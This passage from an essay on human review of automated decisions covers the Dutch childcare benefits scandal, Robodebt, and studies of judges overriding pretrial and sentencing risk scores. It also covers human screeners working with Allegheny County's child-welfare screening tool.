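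The office also had a financial reason to be strict. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, which it was supposed to earn back every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. Each time an official let a family off, the target became harder to meet.

Some officials objected. In March 2017 the office's technical coordinator, who advised on the law, wrote in a memo to the management team that the office had made serious mistakes in CAF 11. It had stopped the allowances of about 300 people on the wrong legal basis and without giving reasons, and had left their objections unanswered for two years. The coordinator recommended compensation, but the managers did not follow the advice. Nobody passed it to the minister, and parliament received the full memo only in 2020.

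### The Council of State changes its mind

One mother of five on a minimum income had to repay €34,566 for 2010. The ruling in her case, published with a commentary by Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), shows how far the strict reading could go. The money had gone into her childminding agency's bank account. She said that hardly any childcare took place, and nobody disputed this. A criminal court convicted two people from the agency of offences connected with false applications, including hers.

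The benefits office reclaimed the money from her in August 2011, after she failed to answer repeated requests for information about her costs. It rejected her objection in March 2017, saying that an applicant remains responsible for her application whoever fills it in and whichever account the money goes to. A district court agreed with the office in 2018.

She won at the Council of State on 23 October 2019. Since 2014 the office had been able to recover money from whoever controlled the bank account, but the judges held that it could not use this power for 2010. But they did not accept that the victim of the crime should therefore bear the whole loss. They found full repayment disproportionate and gave the office 26 weeks to make a new decision.

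To reach this result, the court had to reinterpret Section 26, which Parliament had not amended. The court had previously held that the principle of proportionality in Dutch administrative law could not help parents, because Section 26 required the office to reclaim the full amount and left it no discretion. It now held that the section requires parents to pay what the office reclaims, but does not require the office to reclaim the full amount. The office therefore had discretion, and the principle of proportionality applied to how the office used it.

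In another ruling that day, the court held that a parent who had paid part of the costs could receive an allowance for that part. The mother of five needed equity because the repayment rule made no provision for what had happened to her. Parents who were a few hundred euros short were in no way exceptional, so they mostly needed a better general rule. Two months later the government supplied one in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Toeslagen. Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), a decree on how the office should set the allowance when a parent has paid only part of the costs.

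The court said it had changed its mind because of the large number of cases it had seen and reports by the National Ombudsman and a government advisory council on the debts families were falling into. This reason is a little odd, because a judge needs only one case to see what a demand for €34,566 means to a mother of five on a minimum income. Professor Zijlstra, who analysed the rulings for the 2020 inquiry, could not say what had influenced the court most. He also found that legal scholars had published no criticism of the rulings before 2018.

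The court published a review of its own conduct, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases") (Raad van State, 2021). It concluded that the strict reading suited parents who could account for none of the money, but not those who could account for some of it. Applying the same strict rule to everyone had served equality and legal certainty, but had prevented fair results for people with minor shortcomings. The court said it should have changed course earlier, and apologised. The parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Ceder* (Ceder, 2021) quotes the court's description of its position as "a self-created legal trap".

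The legal commentator Gonzalez Perez disputes that the judges were so rigid, arguing that their rulings had shown a human side since 2013 and that the benefits office was the inflexible party. The court did make some exceptions, for instance in March 2017 for a mother who had stopped paying the childminding agency after the office unlawfully stopped her allowance during the year. But even then the court insisted that it was not weighing proportionality, and Zijlstra thinks these cases do not change the court's strict approach.

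### People at every stage

Officials checked the selected applications by hand and handled objections, and judges heard appeals. The parents therefore already had most of what a legal right to human review would guarantee, but for years it made almost no difference. "Human involvement" is thus a poor description of what was missing.

The people involved lacked different things. Ministers had the power to propose a change in the law, but they knew only of scattered cases and did not ask how many there were. The technical coordinator knew what had gone wrong in CAF 11 but could only advise. Most district judges saw little room for leniency even when they thought a result disproportionate, although a small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the Council of State's line. The Council of State had the files and the time, and it later decided that it had also had the legal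 room, contrary to its earlier view.

Some of the people involved probably did feel empathy. Weekers wanted a softer approach, several senior tax officials later said they had felt uneasy, and some district judges disliked the results they reached. Their unease did little good as long as they believed that the law forbade an exception. The court's review seems to reflect this, because it calls for judges to argue with each other when an outcome feels unjust and to leave room in their precedents for cases they have not yet seen.

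GPT-4o's formalism in the war crimes appeal seems mild compared with that of the Dutch judges, who for eight years kept to a reading that several legal scholars could not find in the text. But the affair gives no reason to think that software would have done better. A program coded in 2009 with the office's reading would have returned zero for every family with a gap, and would still do so unless someone rewrote it. It took people outside the decision-making loop to get the reading changed: parents who kept appealing, their lawyers, the Ombudsman, MPs, and journalists from *Trouw* and *RTL Nieuws*.

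### Experiments on advice from algorithms

Dutch officials also had to decide what to do with the applications that the risk model flagged. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands on how people use such advice. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw predictions about the teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on those predictions.

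If automation bias were at work, people would ignore the warning more often when the prediction came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert. This did not happen in any of the three experiments, which involved 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants. The results show that people did not trust the algorithm more than the expert, but they may have trusted both too much.

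The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about an ethnic minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants did so whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare scandal, and the researchers suggest that it had made them more alert to discrimination. They may also have guessed what the survey was about, and no real teacher's job depended on their answers.

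Through selective adherence, reviewers in a benefits office could add a bias that the model did not have. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 Dutch families and 100 foreign ones. A reviewer who doubts the flag more readily when the family is Dutch might clear 60 of the Dutch families and 40 of the foreign ones, leaving 40 Dutch families and 60 foreign ones under suspicion. The review would help both groups, but it would help the Dutch families more. In the Dutch case the model already used nationality, so a reviewer with the same prejudice would have struggled to notice the model's bias.

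### What changed after 2019

The first compensation went to the parents in CAF 11. By 24 December 2019, 280 of the 287 had received it. The government then widened the scheme, and at the end of 2020 it promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. In January 2021 the cabinet resigned over the affair.

Parliament added hardship provisions to the benefits Act in 2020, sixteen years after the Council of State's advisers had asked for such a provision. Officials can no longer use the excuse that the law contains no exceptions, but the change does not ensure that they grant any. If the ruling of October 2019 is right, the office had discretion under Section 26 all along and did not use it because nobody believed it was there. An office with a savings target and a backlog could read a hardship clause just as narrowly.

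The 2024 inquiry committee wanted a "human measure" (*menselijke maat*) in every part of enforcement, not only in clauses. Dutch politicians often use this term to mean that officials should take account of a person's circumstances. The committee recommended a right to personal contact with the government, easier access to legal aid, common definitions across social security, and an end to treating mistakes as fraud. It also proposed moving the judges out of the Council of State and into the ordinary judiciary, and abolishing the benefits system altogether. Of these proposals, abolition would do most for families like the one with the €115 gap, because they would no longer receive advances that they might have to repay. The committee warned that the causes of the affair were still in place and that it could happen again tomorrow.

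Redress has been slow. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that many parents were still waiting for effective compensation when the inquiry published its findings in February 2024. Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses to testify, were still fighting to get their children back from foster care. For such a family, a payment that corrects the original debt comes very late and does not repair most of the damage.

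### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also sent benefit recipients demands for money they did not owe, but for a different reason. Benefit amounts depended on what recipients earned in each fortnight, but the welfare agency took their yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what they had declared.

For example, a woman might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the second half, truthfully declaring no income while unemployed. Averaging her earnings across the year would assign A$500 to every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income and to owe money. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for payslips. The scheme removed most of those checks and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes years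 later.

Under the law, only her actual earnings counted, so she didn't need an exception. Even a clerk with no sympathy for her would have found no debt by applying the law to her payslips. A Dutch clerk, however, would have sent the demand if he had correctly applied the law as the highest court then understood it.

From 2017, some people won appeals at Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where some members ruled that an average does not prove what a person earned in a given fortnight. The government continued the scheme and did not appeal against these decisions, although an appeal might have produced a binding judgment. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and the following year it promised to refund about A$720 million. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither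 fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

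## Judges who override risk scores before trial

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many places the judge first sees a risk score and can override it. Researchers can study these overrides more easily than most human corrections of automated advice, because courts record what released defendants did next.

In one large study, most judges did worse than the risk-scoring tool when they overrode it, and a few did better. But the researchers counted missed hearings and new arrests, and a judge who makes an exception may have a goal that court databases don't record.

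### How the score reaches the judge

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) describes how a large mid-Atlantic city scores defendants' risk before trial. The city's pretrial agency gives each defendant points for facts such as age, earlier convictions, pending charges and being on probation. One total, from 0 to 73, measures the risk of missing court, and another, from 0 to 30, measures the risk of a new arrest. The agency converts each total to a score from 1 to 6.

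The judge receives a report with both scores and a recommendation. The recommendation is release without conditions for defendants with the lowest scores, and release with regular check-ins by phone or in person for those in the middle. A score of 6 for new arrests always leads to a recommendation to detain, which about 16 per cent of defendants receive. The report also contains facts that don't count towards the scores, such as a detailed description of the charges and whether the defendant is homeless or has a telephone. A pretrial officer can add a warning, for instance that the defendant shows signs of mental illness.

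Judges can override the recommendation for any reason. They can release someone the tool recommends detaining, or detain someone it recommends releasing, either outright or by setting bail the person can't pay. They generally decide before the hearing, based on the report. The hearing usually takes less than five minutes over a video link from the jail, and the judge typically asks no questions, so a defendant with a good explanation may never get to give it.

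Suppose a simplified formula gives 3 points for being under 25, 2 for a pending charge and 3 for each missed hearing, and recommends detention at 10 points or more. A 22-year-old man with a pending charge and two missed hearings scores 11. If he missed both hearings because he was in hospital, a judge who disregards them would count 5 points, too few for detention.

Pretrial risk scores are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and cite an earlier survey of six pretrial tools. When a defendant who went on to miss court or commit a crime was paired with one who did not, the tools gave the first defendant the higher score in roughly 64 to 73 of every hundred pairs, compared with 50 by chance. A judge who has information the formula lacks should, in principle, find many errors to correct.

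### The broken leg

In his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact missing from a formula. A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with 90 per cent, even if the formula had been right about hundreds of other evenings.

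This is the statistical counterpart of Aristotle's man with the ring, because in both cases a new fact removes the reason for applying the rule. The hospital stay is a broken leg in this sense, because the hearings a man missed while in hospital are weak evidence of whether he will turn up when healthy.

However, Meehl asks whether the prediction is wrong about this person, while Aristotle asks whether the lawmaker would have wanted the rule to apply. For example, a mother of three may be correctly assessed as having a 30 per cent chance of missing court, so Meehl's broken-leg exception does not apply, but jailing her may still be unjust because her children would go into care.

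Meehl did not mean the example to justify overrides in general. Few facts in a case file are both as easy to verify and as decisive as a broken leg. In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he argued that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their bad corrections outnumber their good ones.

A judge's overrides can easily add more errors than they correct. Suppose a tool recommends release or detention in 100 cases and gets 20 wrong, and a judge overrides 20 of its recommendations at random. About a fifth of her overrides, or 4, will correct errors, and the other 16 will turn good recommendations into bad decisions. Since 16 of the tool's errors also remain, there are now 32 errors instead of 20.

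If 12 of her 20 overrides correct errors, 8 of the tool's errors remain and she adds 8 of her own, for a total of 16. At 10 she would correct as many errors as she creates, so her overrides reduce the total only if more than half of them are right.

A judge can be better than chance at spotting a tool's errors and still increase the total number of errors. If 8 of her 20 overrides land on errors, she is twice as good as chance at finding them, but she also introduces 12 new errors, so the total rises from 20 to 24. Reducing the total gets harder as the tool improves, because more than half of her overrides must still be right even though there are fewer errors to find.

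The calculation assumes that jailing someone who would have come to court is as bad as releasing someone who would not. Many people would disagree. Suppose a wrongful detention is three times as bad. If all 20 overrides release people, only 5 need to be right to break even, because each right one prevents three units of harm and each wrong one causes one. If all 20 detain people, 15 need to be right. Someone who thinks jail is a grave harm should therefore tolerate many more mistaken releases than mistaken detentions.

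### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the tool's recommendations, close to the rate in the invented example. They released 54 per cent of the defendants recommended for detention and detained 12 per cent of those recommended for release.

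To count errors, the researchers had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of people, and some judges released almost everyone. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate roughly what those jailed by stricter judges would have done.

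They also had to avoid rating judges worse just for being lenient or strict. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 the tool rated safest. Any difference then came from which defendants the judge released, not how many.

On this measure, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. Across all the judges, the people released missed court or were arrested again at a rate averaging 2.4 percentage points higher than under the tool. The study also estimates that 69 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random, although this figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

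For every hundred defendants, the judges released 83, of whom 15.9 per cent, or about 13 people, missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released all hundred, an estimated 14 or 15 would have done so. Jailing the other 17 thus prevented only one or two incidents, which implies that the people jailed were on average less risky than those released. Given the wide margin of error, jail may have prevented somewhat more, but that is still little benefit for locking up 17 people.

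The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them with confidence, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well.

### What the better judges did differently

To compare good and bad overriders, the researchers split the judges into two roughly equal groups. The weaker group contained judges who were at least 90 per cent likely to have done worse than the tool, and the stronger group contained the rest. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and treated the facts in its formula in much the same way. Experience, sex, race and party made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

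The difference seems to come from how the judges used facts outside the formula. Weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted much. They were easier on defendants with warnings on file, which did predict trouble. Among defendants with the same score, weaker judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. Stronger judges more often released people on condition that they accept supervision or treatment for drugs or alcohol.

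Money bail may account for some accidental overrides. In the study, a defendant who cannot pay counts as detained, whatever the judge intended. A judge who overestimates what a defendant can afford may therefore jail someone she meant to free. Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey, in which stronger judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's finances, mental health and addictions when deciding on money bail, and less to demographic facts such as race.

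The weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no such change. Across all the judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and negligible for white ones. Releasing fewer defendants did not detectably reduce missed hearings or new arrests. This reaction to a single case resembles Bloom's spotlight, except that it made judges harsher.

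The researchers also trained a model to imitate each group's usual decisions from the facts used in the risk formula. The stronger judges, a minority, did better than the model of their own habits, and their departures from habit reflected useful information about the defendant. The majority did worse than their model and would have done better by following their habits more consistently. Equity roughly requires a judge to depart from habit, so this comparison is the closest the study comes to testing it.

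The study did not measure empathy, so it does not show whether the better judges had more of it. They paid attention to illness, addiction and poverty, which a person imagining the defendant's life would also notice, but they mostly worked from a written report about someone they had not yet seen. Their success fits the view that equity requires attention to relevant facts at least as well as the view that it requires empathy.

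### Aims that the data omit

All of this evaluates judges as forecasters. In the example of the mother of three, a judge might release her to keep her children out of care, without thinking she is any more likely to come to court. Economists call such considerations omitted payoffs, costs and benefits that matter to the decision-maker but do not appear in the data. A researcher who leaves them out may conclude that a judge forecast badly when the judge had a different aim.

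Suppose a judge has to jail either a single man with a 20 per cent chance of missing court or a mother of three with a 25 per cent chance. The judge jails the man. Over a hundred such pairs, this choice leads to five more missed hearings than the tool's would, which would count as a lack of skill in a study like the one above. But the judge may have estimated both risks perfectly and decided that keeping a hundred families together was worth five missed hearings.

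The reply is that the law did not let her make that trade, because judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of missing court or committing a crime. Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), chose bail decisions in New York City partly because a similar restriction applied there. A judge who frees the mother out of concern for her children therefore exceeds her legal power, even if her reason is humane.

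An equitable judge corrects what the lawmaker failed to foresee, but legislators who restrict bail to questions of risk almost certainly foresaw that defendants would have children. The restriction also protects defendants by stopping a judge from jailing someone for refusing to admit guilt, which she might otherwise treat as morally relevant too.

To check whether other aims explain the results, Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with different definitions of misconduct, and separately for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education and for charges of different severity. In every group, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. This makes it unlikely that the weaker judges were simply favouring, say, the young. But none of the groupings separates parents from other defendants, so concern for families remains a possible explanation. The researchers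 accept that if judges do have other aims, the results still show that they fall short of their legal task, but not necessarily because they predict badly.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following their own algorithm could cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. The gains remained when they allowed for judges caring especially about defendants who were employed or married. Some of the judges' decisions are also hard to explain as compassion. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk nearly as often as those with 48 per cent.

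Rambachan (2024) analysed the same New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and concluded that at least 20 per cent of them make systematic mistakes about risk. This figure is a minimum and comes from another city, so it does not contradict the figure of 90 per cent. It shows how much a claim about bad judges can depend on what the researcher assumes those judges want.

### Young defendants in Virginia

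The law lets judges pursue more aims in sentencing than in bail decisions, so omitted payoffs (aims the risk score doesn't measure) are a bigger problem in sentencing. In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, intended to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges systematically departed from the score's advice in order to be lenient to young defendants.

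Young people get high risk scores because they reoffend more often. But courts have long treated youth as a reason to punish less, on the ground that a teenager is less to blame than an adult for the same act. Youth therefore raises a defendant's score while giving the judge a reason for leniency. A study that looked only at predictions would count this leniency as a mistake, even if the judge agreed that the defendant was likely to reoffend.

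Leniency toward young defendants is a good example of an aim missing from a risk score, but a weaker example of equity, because leniency for every young defendant is another general rule. Virginia could have built it into the formula by removing age. An equitable judge would consider details of the particular case, such as whether a 19-year-old planned the burglary or went along because his older brother told him to. Stevenson and Doleac measured average departures, which cannot show how often judges considered such details.

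The same freedom produced differences that are much harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges departed from the advice in favour of married and employed defendants, and that Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the advice. A judge may spare an employed father because his family needs his wages, or because he reminds the judge of people she knows. The data record both cases the same way. The review suggests that the racial difference reflects bias against people outside the judge's own group.

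The judges were also no more lenient than the tool overall. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that always following the tool's advice would have led to shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. This counts against the assumption that human involvement makes decisions more merciful.

### Recommendations as cover in Kentucky

A risk score gives a judge information, and a recommendation also lets her shift the blame if her decision turns out badly. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated these two effects using a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some bail cases and not in others, while the underlying predictions stayed the same. A lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

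The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant's risk, so something else must have influenced their decisions. Albright's explanation is that a mistake harms a judge less if she was following a recommendation. If a defendant she released commits a crime, she can point out that the official advice was to release him.

A recommendation to release gives cover to a judge who already thinks that a defendant should go home but fears the headlines. This could make an automated system more humane without anyone making an exception. But when the tool recommends detention, a judge who releases the defendant has to take the blame alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards.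 Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed, so electoral pressure made the judges follow these recommendations more often without making their decisions more accurate.

In a July 2023 version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2023) also found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The gap widened because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

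Such a gap can open even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose two judges each give lenient bail to 40 per cent of low-scoring defendants. After the recommendations arrive, one judge raises this to 60 per cent and the other changes nothing. If 80 per cent of low-scoring white defendants and 20 per cent of low-scoring Black defendants come before the judge who became more lenient, the rate of lenient bail rises from 40 per cent for both groups to 56 per cent for white defendants and 44 per cent for Black defendants.

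### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial is the clearest test of whether a score changes decisions. In 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly determined whether the judge received a widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment. The judge could release the defendant on a signature or require a small or large cash payment. Ben-Michael and colleagues reported the results in 2025, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as the first of its kind in a working court.

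Seeing the score did not significantly change how often judges' decisions were wrong in either direction. Judges who saw it made the decision it recommended about 70 per cent of the time, but it did not necessarily influence them that often, because a judge who would have released most of these people anyway will often agree with a tool that recommends releasing most of them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the tool's recommendations with judges' unaided decisions. This time the judges did better, because the tool would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often. This does not necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding that 90 per cent of judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies made different comparisons. The Wisconsin study used the tool's recommendations unchanged, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted their tool to release as many people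 as each judge did. A tool can be good at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend cash bail too often if its designers set the threshold too low. The studies also examined different tools and courts.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research mostly from 2010 to 2025 and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. The review also finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores. Judges often override them, and in Virginia the score's influence declined over time. Automation bias, which worries many lawyers, does not seem to be the main problem in these courtrooms.

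This evidence concerns fairly old technology. Most of the tools in use are simple point systems, not machine learning, and none of these trials gave judges advice from a language model that had been given the whole case file. Such a model could pick up a hospital stay mentioned in a lawyer's letter. No one knows whether judges would override its advice more wisely.

### Judges who follow rules of their own

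Defenders of human judgment often contrast a formula with a judge who considers the whole person. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that contrast on 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Most of the cases were the more serious misdemeanours, in which the magistrate hears from both sides and decides whether to release the defendant without requiring cash up front.

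The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, five or fewer questions correctly reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions. But the researchers had first removed the cases that no good simple model could explain, about 18 per cent of the total. For a magistrate with that share removed, 85 per cent of the remaining cases is about 70 per cent of all cases. One would also look for equity among the removed cases, since simple models do not explain them.

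Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for 100 of the overrides. Some came from mistakes on forms, such as ticking the box for both kinds of bail. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county. The rest depended on details that the database lacked. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate noted this, and that he knew his next court date, before releasing him. This is a real broken-leg case, almost identical to the hospital example. In another pair of cases with the same charge of assaulting a family member, the magistrate released a man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle but not a man who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby.

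The researchers call these cases noise, which is reasonable when the aim is to find the rule a magistrate usually follows but misleading when the concern is equity. The custody case seems to be a justified exception that a formula limited to the database would have missed. But a magistrate's failure to tick the right box looks the same in the data, so a high rate of unexplained decisions is very weak evidence of how humane a magistrate is.

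The magistrates also followed different rules. Two similar defendants got the same result 76 per cent of the time when they came before the same magistrate, but only about 55 per cent of the time, close to a coin toss, when they came before different ones. For defendants aged 24 or under, the models of two of the magistrates gave different results in 94 per cent of cases. Selden's complaint about the Chancellor's foot fits unusually well here, because each magistrate has a fairly steady measure that differs from the others'.

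Some of that disagreement may come from details missing from the database, since two cases that look alike there may differ as much as the two assaults did. To separate good overrides from bad ones, someone would have to read a large sample of the magistrates' written reasons, without knowing the outcomes, and judge whether each reason justified overriding the score. They would then have to check whether other defendants with the same excuse got the same treatment. Even then, it would be hard to find a defendant whose magistrate never asked why he missed court, because his file would contain no excuse.

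## Human review in child-welfare screening and health insurance

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also use a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a family. At the US health insurer Cigna, according to press reports, doctors signed claim denials that software had prepared. In both cases, a qualified person had to act before the system's output took effect, but the county's staff could look into a family's circumstances, while Cigna's doctors reportedly had about a second for each case.

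### How Allegheny County screens a report

Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours report worries about a child to the county. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse as the state defines it. Most reports allege neglect, and for these a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor makes the final decision. If there is an investigation, an investigator visits the home and speaks to people such as teachers and relatives. In severe cases a court may order the child's removal. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a frightening and needless investigation.

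Since August 2016 the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores a report from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. The first version estimated how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and how likely someone was to report the child again if it did not. It used records of earlier welfare reports, crime, mental health treatment and public benefits. The screener saw only the highest score for any child in the report.

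Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that the screener gathers information and makes a recommendation before running the tool, then passes everything to the supervisor. This order is sensible because the screener forms a view before the score can anchor it, but the supervisor sees the score along with the report.

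The county has since revised the tool several times. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the third version, the latest at the time of writing. It predicts only whether a court will remove the child within two years. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the tool recommends no investigation, which the screener can override without approval. Investigators never see the score.

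### When the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. For instance, database queries returned zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether screeners had followed the wrong ones, an experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately.

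The screeners had paid some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it was introduced, but chose different ones. Among the families with the highest recalculated scores, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

The screeners didn't follow the score blindly either. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated about 30 per cent of families if the score was correct or too high, and almost 60 per cent if it was too low. After an investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. The screeners had apparently seen signs of trouble that the faulty score didn't reflect.

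They were worse at protecting families from scores that were too high. The tool marked some families for mandatory investigation only because of the fault. The county investigated 57 per cent of these families, compared with 66 per cent of all the families the tool marked. Below the top range, an inflated score made little difference to how well they spotted the error. This failure matters more for equity, because families with inflated scores are the ones who need somebody to say that the rule does not fit.

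In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the score the tool should have calculated, and even that intended score may have been a poor estimate of the danger. The screeners could also open the records that the software had misread, so some of their corrections needed only careful reading. Some of the differences between the original and recalculated scores arose because facts changed later, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. If some of those new facts came from investigations, they could have raised the recalculated scores of the families that screeners had chosen to investigate, making the screeners look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the software fault did.

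The screeners had another advantage, which may not last: they had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed. Lingwei Cheng, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced screeners followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions without it. Child-welfare agencies lose staff quickly, so an office could keep the same written procedure while fewer and fewer of its screeners are able to question the score.

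### Who narrowed the racial gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the county's decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family that scored 15 or more. In April 2022 the county sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

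| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The staff produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. But nobody had proposed using the tool alone, which would also have led to investigations of many more families. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, and in the original data the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 upwards. The gap hardly changed after the office adopted the tool.

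Rittenhouse and her co-authors seem to credit the tool. They followed reports of neglect from 2010 to 2019 and found that the gap between reports involving Black and white children, initially about 11 points, shrank by about 3 points after the tool was introduced. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or roughly half. Two of the co-authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, so they have a stake in this result. The data also don't cover later years.

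The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Decisions made by staff with a tool can be less unequal than the tool's decisions alone and also less unequal than the decisions staff made without it. The size of the tool's effect on staff decisions is less certain, since Stapleton and colleagues found almost no change when they studied a shorter period and counted children instead of reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found the improvement mainly among high-risk families, for whom investigation is the default. If they are right, part of the improvement came from giving staff less freedom to make exceptions.

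A randomised trial outside Pittsburgh offers some support for combining workers' judgement with a risk score. *Better Together?* (Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving child-protection workers access to a score reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. It also reports fewer hospital admissions for child injuries, and says the results suggest that the score freed workers to concentrate on other details of the allegation. But only 4 per cent of the children in that agency's cases were Black, so the racial finding may not apply in a place like Pittsburgh.

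None of these studies could show whether the tool or the staff were more accurate. In the original data, the tool alone was right 51.0 per cent of the time and the staff 46.5 per cent, but in the corrected data the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the staff. Stapleton and colleagues therefore withdrew any conclusion about accuracy. The studies judged whether a decision was right by whether anyone reported the child again within two months or the county removed the child within two years, and the decision to investigate affects both outcomes.

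### What the screeners considered

Judging whether screeners made a fair exception for a particular family requires knowing their reasons, which a smaller racial gap doesn't show. In July 2021 the researchers watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, who said they assessed the whole report and adjusted for things the tool handled badly.

A post on the study by GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, gives the example of a screener handling a report about parents and drugs. She looked at the criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse and set aside an old prison sentence because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

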